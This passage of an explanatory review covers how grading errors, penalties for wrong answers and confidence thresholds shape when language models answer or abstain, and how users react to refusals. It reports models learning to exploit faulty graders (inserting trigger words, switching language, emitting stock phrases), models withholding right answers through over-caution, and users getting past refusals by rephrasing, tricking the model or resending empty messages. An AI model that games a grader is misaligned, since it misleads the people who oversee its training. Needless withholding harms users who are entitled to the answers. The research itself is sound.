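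The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B model on programming problems. Reversing every test result for a randomly chosen 30% of groups of answers lowered the model's final score by about 2 points, while reversing the results for 10% of individual answers lowered its best score by nearly 4. They also tried accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones at unequal rates, but warn that this experiment cannot show in general which error is worse.

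### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A model can learn to exploit a grader's errors if they are consistent, but not if they are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty graders. One grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learnt to do the sums, but later than usual.

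Another grader accepted any reply that contained the word "python". The model learnt to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its replies with it but still did most of the reasoning correctly, and its final accuracy was 64.3%. Raising λ would not have helped in either case, because replies containing the accepted word never incur the penalty.

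A grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much it would harm training. Egashira and colleagues compared two graders that accepted wrong sums if they were close to the right one. One accepted sums that were either too high or too low, while the other accepted errors in only one direction. The one-directional grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

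Faults like these also occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that accepted replies containing only a stock opening phrase. A model trained against it produced just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

Many false acceptances are less dangerous, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary programming tests that let some wrong programs through. These false acceptances raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 training steps.

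False acceptances matter more when right answers are rare. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide repeated attempts among questions after training, using a grader to detect success. The benefit of a better division survived a false rejection rate of 20% but almost disappeared at a false acceptance rate of 5%. If only 5% of attempts are right and the grader accepts 5% of the wrong ones, nearly half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

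A developer using the three-way reward can therefore manage false rejections more easily than false acceptances. False rejections can distort the threshold badly, but a developer who measures their rate can offset them by lowering λ. No choice of λ can correct a false acceptance that the model has learnt to trigger.

### Language models as graders

Developers use language models as graders when no rule can judge an answer, and these graders often err towards accepting wrong answers. The clearest recent evidence comes from a task other than question answering. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 records of AI agents using computers and phones. Human annotators classed 57% of the records as failures. The models accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and an agent's claim that it had finished easily misled them. On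 the 284 hardest records, the average model was right only 52% of the time.

This judge has to follow as many as 100 steps of screenshots and actions, so its error rates do not carry over to question answering. Some graders of written answers err the other way, by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. With that grader, even a λ of 2 would teach a model never to answer.

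Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, show how to make a grader strict about claims it cannot check. They trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact, −3 for each false one and 0 for each omitted one. This is a three-way reward for individual facts, with a λ of 1.5 and a threshold of 60%.

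An automated fact-checker could score the texts, but it was too slow and expensive to run throughout training. Kang and colleagues therefore used it to score a limited number of examples, and trained a *reward model* to predict those scores. For an unfamiliar claim, such a model tends to predict the typical score of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If many of those examples were true, it will overestimate the score of a made-up fact.

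Their "conservative" reward model avoids this through its choice of training examples:

1. Llama 2 7B writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. The fact-checker scores the answers.
3. A copy of Llama 2 7B learns to predict the scores.

When Llama writes about an unfamiliar subject, it mostly gets the facts wrong. These texts therefore have low scores, and the conservative reward model, which is trained on them, learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores too. The standard reward model used for comparison was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which contain many true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama. It greatly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative model did not.

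Kang and colleagues then trained one version of Llama 2 7B with each reward model. The version trained with the conservative reward model gave far fewer false facts than the version trained with the standard one, and about as many true facts, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. It also gave far fewer false facts than the model had before reinforcement learning, and at least as many true ones. For example, when asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the earlier model named characters, actors and a town, while the new one wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

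The writer lost few true facts to the grader's strictness, probably because both started from the same model. Most of the claims that the grader could not confirm were ones the writer would have got wrong. A writer that could look facts up would probably lose more, because the same grader would also mark down true facts that it could not confirm.

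## How many correct answers does caution cost?

Even a model trained with a perfect grader has to choose which of its answers to withhold. It loses few right answers if its confidence is high for those and low for wrong ones. If the confidence levels overlap, any cut-off that catches all the errors also withholds some right answers.

### Why calibration is not enough

A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence cut-off can separate its wrong answers from its right ones. To halve the 400 errors it makes on 1,000 questions, a developer would have to withhold half its answers at random, losing 300 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. For a model that is right 90% of the time, withholding at random would lose nine right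 answers for every error avoided.

Real confidence scores do carry some information. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much information is enough. They generated 25,000 answers, three-quarters of them right, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped heavily (AUROC 0.71). Yona and colleagues then adjusted the scores until their calibration was almost perfect, so that right answers would be lost only because of poor discrimination.

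Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the right answers. The error rate here is the share of all questions, including those the model declines, that it answers wrongly. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fall from 250 to 50 and right answers fall from 750 to 360. The table shows how many right answers the same reduction discards at other levels of discrimination. The top row uses simple proportion, and the others use Yona and colleagues' percentages.

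| AUROC | Right answers lost, out of 750 | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (withholding at random) | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| 0.71 | 390 | 200 | 1.95 |
| 0.85 | about 210 | 200 | about 1.05 |
| 0.95 or more | fewer than 38 | 200 | below 0.2 |

At a 5% error rate in this sense and an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 410 questions and gets 50 of them wrong, so its selective accuracy is only 88%. In the simulation, if a developer wanted 95% of the given answers to be right, the model could give only about 20 of its 750 right answers.

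The break-even penalty of 1.95 also makes the strict setting look suitable for more people than it is. Withheld answers near the cut-off are about 82% likely to be right, so that cut-off is best only for users with a λ of about 4.6. For users with a λ of 2, the best cut-off is 67%, which in the simulation gives about 641 right answers and 145 wrong ones, for a score of 351. With the same λ, the strict setting scores 260 and answering everything scores 250.

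### How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values from earlier studies and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. No method they reviewed came close to 0.95 on questions that depend on factual knowledge. However, the models named in the survey are several generations old.

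Yona and colleagues conjecture that the limit may be fundamental, because models assign some false claims as much confidence as true ones. They cite an experiment in which models trained to confess learnt to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not factual errors. Others argue that models contain more information about their own accuracy than current methods can extract. Yona and colleagues are sceptical but accept that better methods could reduce the number of correct answers lost to caution. For now, they would have models hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

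They also ask researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, since two methods with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of right answers at the error rate a developer needs. Raising the cut-off on the same model reduces errors without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A better method should keep more right answers at the same error rate. They recommend testing for side effects as well, because a model that has learnt to decline obscure questions often gives evasive answers about well-known facts too.

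### What eleven models withheld

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured how many correct answers were lost to caution by comparing each abstention with the answer the same model gave when it had to choose. The study tested eleven models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the ordinary runs, a model reasoned step by step and picked an option. In the cautious runs, it first listed the information it needed and rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, then answered only if its average confidence reached a cut-off.

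With the cut-off at 0.9, a typical model abstained on about 100 questions. Its ordinary answer had been wrong on 31% of them, which Şenol calls correct abstentions, and right on the other 69%, which he calls lost value. The models therefore withheld about 2.2 right answers for each wrong one. This is still far better than abstaining at random, which would have withheld between six and seven right answers for each wrong one, because the models got 87% of the questions right in the ordinary runs.

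Şenol argues that lost value is a measure of how much work the system passes on for review, not an error. That is reasonable if a person reviews the withheld questions, but otherwise the user misses the answers.

Most of the loss in right answers came from the last increase in the cut-off, from 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.8, the models gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 2.6 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than in the ordinary runs, so the break-even penalty was about 1.4. Going to 0.9 removed another 4.5 right answers but only 1.6 more wrong ones, so the break-even penalty for that step was about 2.8.

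Şenol also gave five of the models 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, where they were wrong much more often.

| Test | Right: ordinary / cautious | Wrong: ordinary / cautious | Break-even penalty | Break-even penalty if abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 86.9% / 78.7% | 13.1% / 8.9% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.8% / 55.6% | 41.2% / 27.4% | 0.23 | 1.4 |

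With the same cut-off, the same procedure withheld more than eight times as many correct answers per error avoided on TruthfulQA as on Natural Questions. Part of the difference arises because the procedure separated right answers from wrong ones better on Natural Questions, but much of it arises because an accurate model has fewer errors to catch. A developer who chooses a cut-off by testing on hard questions may therefore lose far more right answers than expected when users ask easier questions.

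The TruthfulQA figures may be unreliable. With a plain prompt and no option to abstain, Mistral 7B got 89.1% right and GPT-5.5 got 89.0%, although GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model. Eight of the eleven models scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. They may all have been trained on this public test, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. If the reference answers are wrong, some of the "errors" that caution avoided were right answers, and the true cost is higher than 2.

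### Questions that have no answer

Besides withholding wrong answers, a question-answering system must recognise questions that have no correct answer, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a single confidence score can identify both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. He gave five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset.

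The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the five models, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84. They were much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. On average, Gemma 2 2B was slightly more confident in its answers to unanswerable questions than in its wrong answers to answerable ones. A cut-off high enough to withhold most of the replies to unanswerable questions will therefore also withhold most of the right answers.

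Wagner compared this with a system that uses two thresholds. Before the model writes anything, a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, estimates whether the question is answerable. The system answers only if both the probe's score and the model's confidence are high enough. Wagner required every method to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones.

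For Llama-3.1-8B, a single confidence threshold met both limits but let through only 5 of the test's 16 right answers. Two thresholds let through 12, and a third method, which learnt to combine the two signals into one score, let through 13. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, a confidence threshold alone could not meet the limits, and two thresholds let through 8 of its 17 right answers.

These counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, and Llama met both limits in 68. A bigger problem is that the probe's task was easy. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are about different subjects from its answerable ones, so a simple program that looked only at the words in each question reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe.

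Wagner's second test used real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", half of which contained a false premise. The wording alone did little to distinguish these from the sound questions (0.59), and the probe's score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Trained classifiers that used only the models' confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. When Wagner set the probe's threshold to let through no more than 15% of the false-premise questions, the 7B and 8B models answered only about a quarter of the sound questions, and the 3B model answered 9%. The good detection results in the first test therefore greatly understate how many correct answers real users would lose to this kind of caution.

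An alternative was to tell the model to watch for false premises. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, for instance by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When the instruction was added only to questions the probe selected, Llama wrongly challenged just 14% of the sound questions but caught only 42% of the false premises.

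In Wagner's results for two models, a classifier using the model's internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones better than one using its confidence. The AUROC was 0.86 with activations and 0.64 with confidence for Qwen2.5-14B, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations in these models therefore contain useful information that the confidence scores miss, but no classifier reached 0.95, the level at which caution loses almost no correct answers.

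### Where leading models stand

Yona and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in leading models, using published results from SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 test of short factual questions. Most models declined few questions and got many wrong. Those that declined more made fewer errors but gave fewer right answers, and no model combined many right answers with few errors. This pattern fits their argument, but comparing different models can't prove it, because a model with few right answers may be withholding what it knows or may know less.

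More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) designed it to test both factual recall and whether models abstain when they don't know the answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the same as the three-way reward with λ at 1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

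The benchmark also has a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the system did not get right. For example, a system that gets 56 questions right, gets 14 wrong and declines 30 has a net score of 42 and a hallucination rate of 14/44, or 32%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in November 2026 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The other shares in the table can be calculated from the published scores, with rounding.

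| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | **54** | **45** |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1. The two systems score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.54 times the reward for a right one, so Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. When Carbon answers, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

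Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. That means it gives at least 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and at most 3 fewer wrong ones. Only users with a λ above 3, and perhaps well above it, would be better off with Argon than with Carbon.

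The hallucination rate is a poor guide to over-abstention because it falls when a model withholds a right answer as well as when it withholds an error. If Fable 5.1 withheld one more right answer in every hundred questions, its rate would fall from 69% to 67%, compared with 66% if it withheld one more error. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question. The rate can also rise when a model becomes more useful. If, in every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 correctly answered one that it now declines, its rate would rise to 71% with no extra errors.

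The hallucination rate also affects incentives because Artificial Analysis uses it in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. For Fable 5.1, the gain in accuracy from that extra right answer would roughly offset the loss from the higher hallucination rate.

### More knowledge or better self-knowledge?

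Yona and colleagues claim that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know. The history of AA-Omniscience allows a rough test of this claim.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models led because they made fewer errors, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked well mainly because they got more questions right.

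Several later gains fit the claim. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous record-holder, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat the previous leader by seven points, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to higher accuracy. The company also found that accuracy rises strongly with size among open models, as one would expect if bigger models store more facts.

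Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1, released in September, answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more often, so its net score was no better.

| Model (version 1 of the test) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
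| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 give the same share of wrong answers, but Fable 5's share of right answers is ten percentage points higher. Fable 5 still has the higher hallucination rate, because that rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, and Fable 5 has fewer of those questions.

The clearest counterexample is the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis measured early in 2026. Per hundred questions, right answers fell by one and wrong answers by 18, for a break-even penalty of less than 0.1. If Gemini 3 Pro had avoided those 18 errors by declining questions at random, it would have lost 25 right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had more factual knowledge, which would hide some of the right answers lost to caution, but that alone can't explain why it answered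 far fewer questions and still got almost as many right.

A simple calculation separates the effect of knowledge from that of caution. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question, so each extra answer that another model knows should replace a wrong answer with a right one and raise the net score by two points. Fable 5.1 got 11 more questions right per hundred than Gemini 3 Pro, so knowledge accounts for about 22 points of its 27-point lead. Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 3 Pro by 38 points but got only about 3 more questions right per hundred, so knowledge accounts for just 5 or 6 points of its lead.

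The comparison with Carbon spans two versions of the test. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, and it warns against comparing scores directly between versions. But Fable 5.1 was tested on both, and it got 67% right and 24% wrong on the old version and 68% right and 22% wrong on the new one. A change of about two points is too small to affect the conclusion. Yona and colleagues' claim describes Anthropic's progress in 2026 well, but Google's gains came mostly from declining to answer.

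How many correct answers Carbon loses through caution depends on what it would have answered when it declined. If it would match Fable 5.1's 68% when forced to answer every question, it loses 9 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 27 wrong ones, for a break-even penalty of about 0.34. With confidence scores like those in Yona and colleagues' simulation, a model with 68% accuracy could reduce its errors to 5% only by cutting its right answers to about a quarter of all questions, whereas Carbon still gets 59% right.

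On the same assumption, Carbon shows 86% of its right answers and withholds 86% of its wrong ones. If higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right, its AUROC must be at least 0.86. That is just above the range in Yona and colleagues' survey, so the older figures probably overstate how many correct answers users lose to caution with the best current models.

If Carbon would instead get 80% right when forced to answer, it is withholding 21 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 15 errors, and its break-even penalty is 1.4. No model has come close to 80% on this test, so the lower estimate of withheld right answers is more likely. Evaluators could find out by making Carbon answer the questions it declined and counting the right answers, as Şenol did for his eleven models.

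## How do users respond to a system that often declines?

Gemini 4 Carbon keeps its error rate low by leaving up to 37% of the questions on AA-Omniscience without a full answer. In a September 2025 article for *The Conversation*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield predicted that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would soon leave for a system that gave confident answers. Xing also argued that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which makes every reply more expensive.

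A developer can get a confidence score with almost no extra computation. RLCR adds only a few words to each reply, and a model already calculates word probabilities as it writes the answer. Some other methods, such as answering twice and comparing the answers, do need much more computation.

The claim about users is mostly conjecture. Xing supports it with an observation from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings, but a display of sensor readings is very different from a chatbot. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because it depends on what people ask. Carbon's 37% comes from questions chosen to be hard.

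One reply to Xing is that users see every "I don't know" but miss many plausible errors, so their reactions don't reliably show which failure hurts them more. Several experiments bear on both the prediction and the reply.

### Users prefer a wrong answer to none

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 general-knowledge questions each, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. In the other four groups, the system declined two or four questions, with or without a short reason, such as conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

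| Reply | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Right answer | about 3.8 |
| Wrong answer | about 3.0 |
| Declined with a reason, 2 of 18 questions | 1.9 |
| Declined with a reason, 4 of 18 questions | 1.4 |
| Declined without a reason | 1.2 |

(The first two figures combine the average for the group that always got an answer, 3.38, with the gap of 0.75 between right and wrong answers.)

Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with the system declining to answer, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason for declining helped when the system rarely declined, but made no significant difference when it declined four times.

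These ratings would make a very poor reward, because a model trained on them should always guess. If they are scaled so that an unexplained abstention scores 0 and a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores about +0.7, which makes the error penalty λ negative. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on human preferences could teach models to guess in this way. People voting between pairs of chatbot replies show a similar bias, at least against refusals on ethical grounds. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 such votes in which these refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies.

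After the last question, participants rated the system's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and whether they would use it again. Despite the dissatisfaction, the combined ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups, including the group whose system was the most cautious and declined 22% of the questions. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never declined higher than the others, by 0.41 points. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so making the system less cautious to please them would expose them to errors they were less likely to spot.

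Participants did not rate the cautious systems' answers as more accurate, either. They were correct, because the researchers had replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers with abstentions, so half of the answers given were right in every group. Nahar and colleagues take the ratings to mean that users don't recognise caution as a sign of being selective, but these systems were not selective. A real system that declines its doubtful questions should be right more often when it does answer, and users might notice that.

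The experiment also can't test whether people would stop using a system that often declines, because participants had not chosen the questions, did not need the answers and were paid to finish.

### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev used records of real conversations with 15 models to study whether refusals make users leave. Chatbots refuse mostly risky requests, and people who make those requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so simply comparing refusals with answers would overstate the effect of refusals. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the difference to about 3 points.

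The adjustment relies on randomness in models' responses. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils an identical or nearly identical one, so mainly chance separates the users who were refused from those who weren't. Kireyev made 13 reasonably precise comparisons, each for one model on one collection of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

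The effect also depended on the users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for its risky requests.

These figures measure reactions to refusals of risky requests, and a person who is denied a violent story may react differently from one who is told that the chatbot doesn't know a date. The figures also stop at the next message, so they don't show whether users who left came back later. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. Since satisfied users leave too, the figures may understate how many users a refusal drives away.

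The closest test of Xing's 30% used an older and simpler task. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether phrases such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand" described a laptop or a jacket. A program with scripted output suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous phrases, about a third of the total, it suggested the right label to one group, suggested the wrong label to another, and declined to suggest a label to the last group.

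Participants rated the program that declined a third of the phrases as no less competent or trustworthy than the one that was always right. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference, but the average competence ratings of 5.6 and 5.8 out of 7 suggest no large drop in confidence. However, people also found the declined phrases hard to label, which may have made declining seem reasonable. They may be less forgiving when a chatbot declines a question that looks simple.

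These results suggest that people dislike "I don't know", as Xing claims, but they give little support to the prediction that a 30% rate would drive most users away. A proper test would follow people for weeks while they used a cautious system for their own questions and could switch to another.

### Do users notice the errors?

Users in the labelling study mostly did not respond to whether the program declined. They rated a program that gave the wrong label for every ambiguous phrase as highly as one that declined to label those phrases and one that labelled them correctly. Users of the program that gave wrong labels got only 42% of the ambiguous phrases right, compared with 69% when the program declined and 76% when it gave the right label. More than half of them said that its suggestions had not influenced them.

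These three percentages give a rough estimate of λ based on users' accuracy. Compared with declining, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 7 points and a wrong one lowered it by 27. Dividing harm by benefit gives a λ of 27/7, or about 3.9, which puts the threshold for answering at 79%. The estimate is rough because the 7-point gain was not statistically significant. It also applies to people who were already right 69% of the time without a suggestion, so they had less to gain from a right suggestion than to lose from a wrong one.

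Real conversations also suggest that errors often go unnoticed, though less clearly than the headline figure implies. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

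Users who give no sign of noticing a failure may still have noticed it. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly, and some of those users probably left because they saw that the answer was useless. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain within the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

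Potts and Sudhof also had newer models reply to 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition. But no user read the new replies, so this result is evidence of how often models fail, not of what people notice. The study also excluded conversations in which the model refused immediately, so it doesn't directly compare how users react to errors with how they react to refusals.

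### Hiding the doubtful parts

A system that writes a long answer can withhold the doubtful parts and show the rest. In *Hide or Highlight*, presented at the AIES conference on AI ethics, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this on 148 IBM employees in 22 countries. Each participant read four short biographies of little-known people, written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the claims were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check Wikipedia first. The text came in five versions, each shown to 27 to 33 people.

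| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Wish to use it (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% |
| Right facts highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 2.83 | 86% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 2.90 | 90% |

People trusted the system significantly more when it removed the wrong facts or made them vague, for instance by replacing "Paris in 1950" with "another country in the 1950s". Highlighting the errors did not raise trust. Removing errors or making them vague also led to better judgments than highlighting them, though the improvement over unmarked text was not statistically significant.

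Participants' wish to use the system followed the same pattern as their trust, but the differences were not significant. Do and Geyer suggest that a short session may change what people think of a system without making them want to use it.

This result seems to conflict with that of Nahar and colleagues, who found that declining did not improve ratings of the system. The results probably differ because hiding errors in IBM's experiment made the remaining text more accurate, while declining in Nahar's left accuracy at 50% on the questions the system answered. IBM's participants also always got some text, a biography with gaps marked by "[..]".

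The IBM experiment measures how withholding errors helps readers, but not how withholding right answers harms them. Human annotators had already labelled every fact, and the system hid only those labelled wrong. A real system would also hide some true facts. Readers who had barely heard of the people in the biographies would not have noticed these were missing, since they rated the shortened texts only slightly less complete (3.07 compared with 3.45), and the difference was not significant.

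### When AI advice replaces the user's own "I don't know"

Users can abstain too, by ignoring a chatbot's doubtful answer and admitting that they don't know. When they do, the chatbot does little harm by giving a wrong answer instead of withholding it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people abstain in this way, in five experiments with 3,132 participants.

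Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Only some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that the model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is the three-way reward with λ at 1. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

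| Experiment | Without AI: right / wrong / declined | With AI: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 28% / 55% / 17% | 10% / 89% / 1% |
| 2, paid | 33% / 46% / 21% | 17% / 81% / 2% |
| 3, unpaid | 28% / 40% / 32% | 11% / 87% / 2% |
| 3, paid | 27% / 32% / 41% | 16% / 76% / 8% |
| 4, unpaid | 27% / 38% / 35% | 7% / 92% / 1% |
| 4, paid | 27% / 34% / 39% | 14% / 79% / 7% |

Without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without AI (9.2% versus 27.5% across the three experiments). In the second experiment, the only one that measured this, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. Payment made people with AI more accurate but did not come close to restoring their willingness to decline. It also made people consult the AI less often in the two experiments where they had the choice.

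The unpaid participants had no reason to decline, because they faced no penalty for a wrong guess. At a λ of 1, the paid participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so they were right to answer by their own estimate, but they were far too confident in the AI's advice.

These results raise the estimated harm of a false acceptance, because they show that users don't reliably filter out wrong answers. In the paid version of the third experiment, access to the AI added 44 wrong answers per hundred questions. About 33 of them replaced an "I don't know", and the other 11 replaced answers that people would have got right on their own. Users' extra confidence probably makes them less likely to check the answer later, although the experiments did not test this.

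The choice of λ also depends on how much a right answer helps the user. In the same paid condition, people without AI scored −0.05 per question and people with it scored −0.60, so the bad advice lowered their score by 0.55 points. Perfect advice could have raised the score from −0.05 to at most 1, a gain of 1.05. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore at least about half the reward for a right one. This bound is far below the 3.9 from the labelling study, partly because these participants knew so little about the films that a right answer could have helped them a lot. A system for novices may therefore need a lower λ than one for experts, unless the novices' errors do more damage.

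Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and they say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 failed on the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right. The comparison group had no AI, which is different from having an assistant that says "I don't know". Such an assistant might encourage its users to decline too, or lead them to guess.

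### What a false rejection costs the user

A user who gets "I don't know" can ask again, look elsewhere or give up. Kireyev examined the follow-up messages that users sent after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick the model into complying.

Users can sometimes get an answer by asking again after a refusal. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the follow-ups to a refusal were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused to write. If a cautious system's replies vary in the same way, persistent users can get answers that its threshold would otherwise withhold. For example, if a system lets through 37% of its wrong answers and each try is independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets through rises to 60% when a user asks twice.

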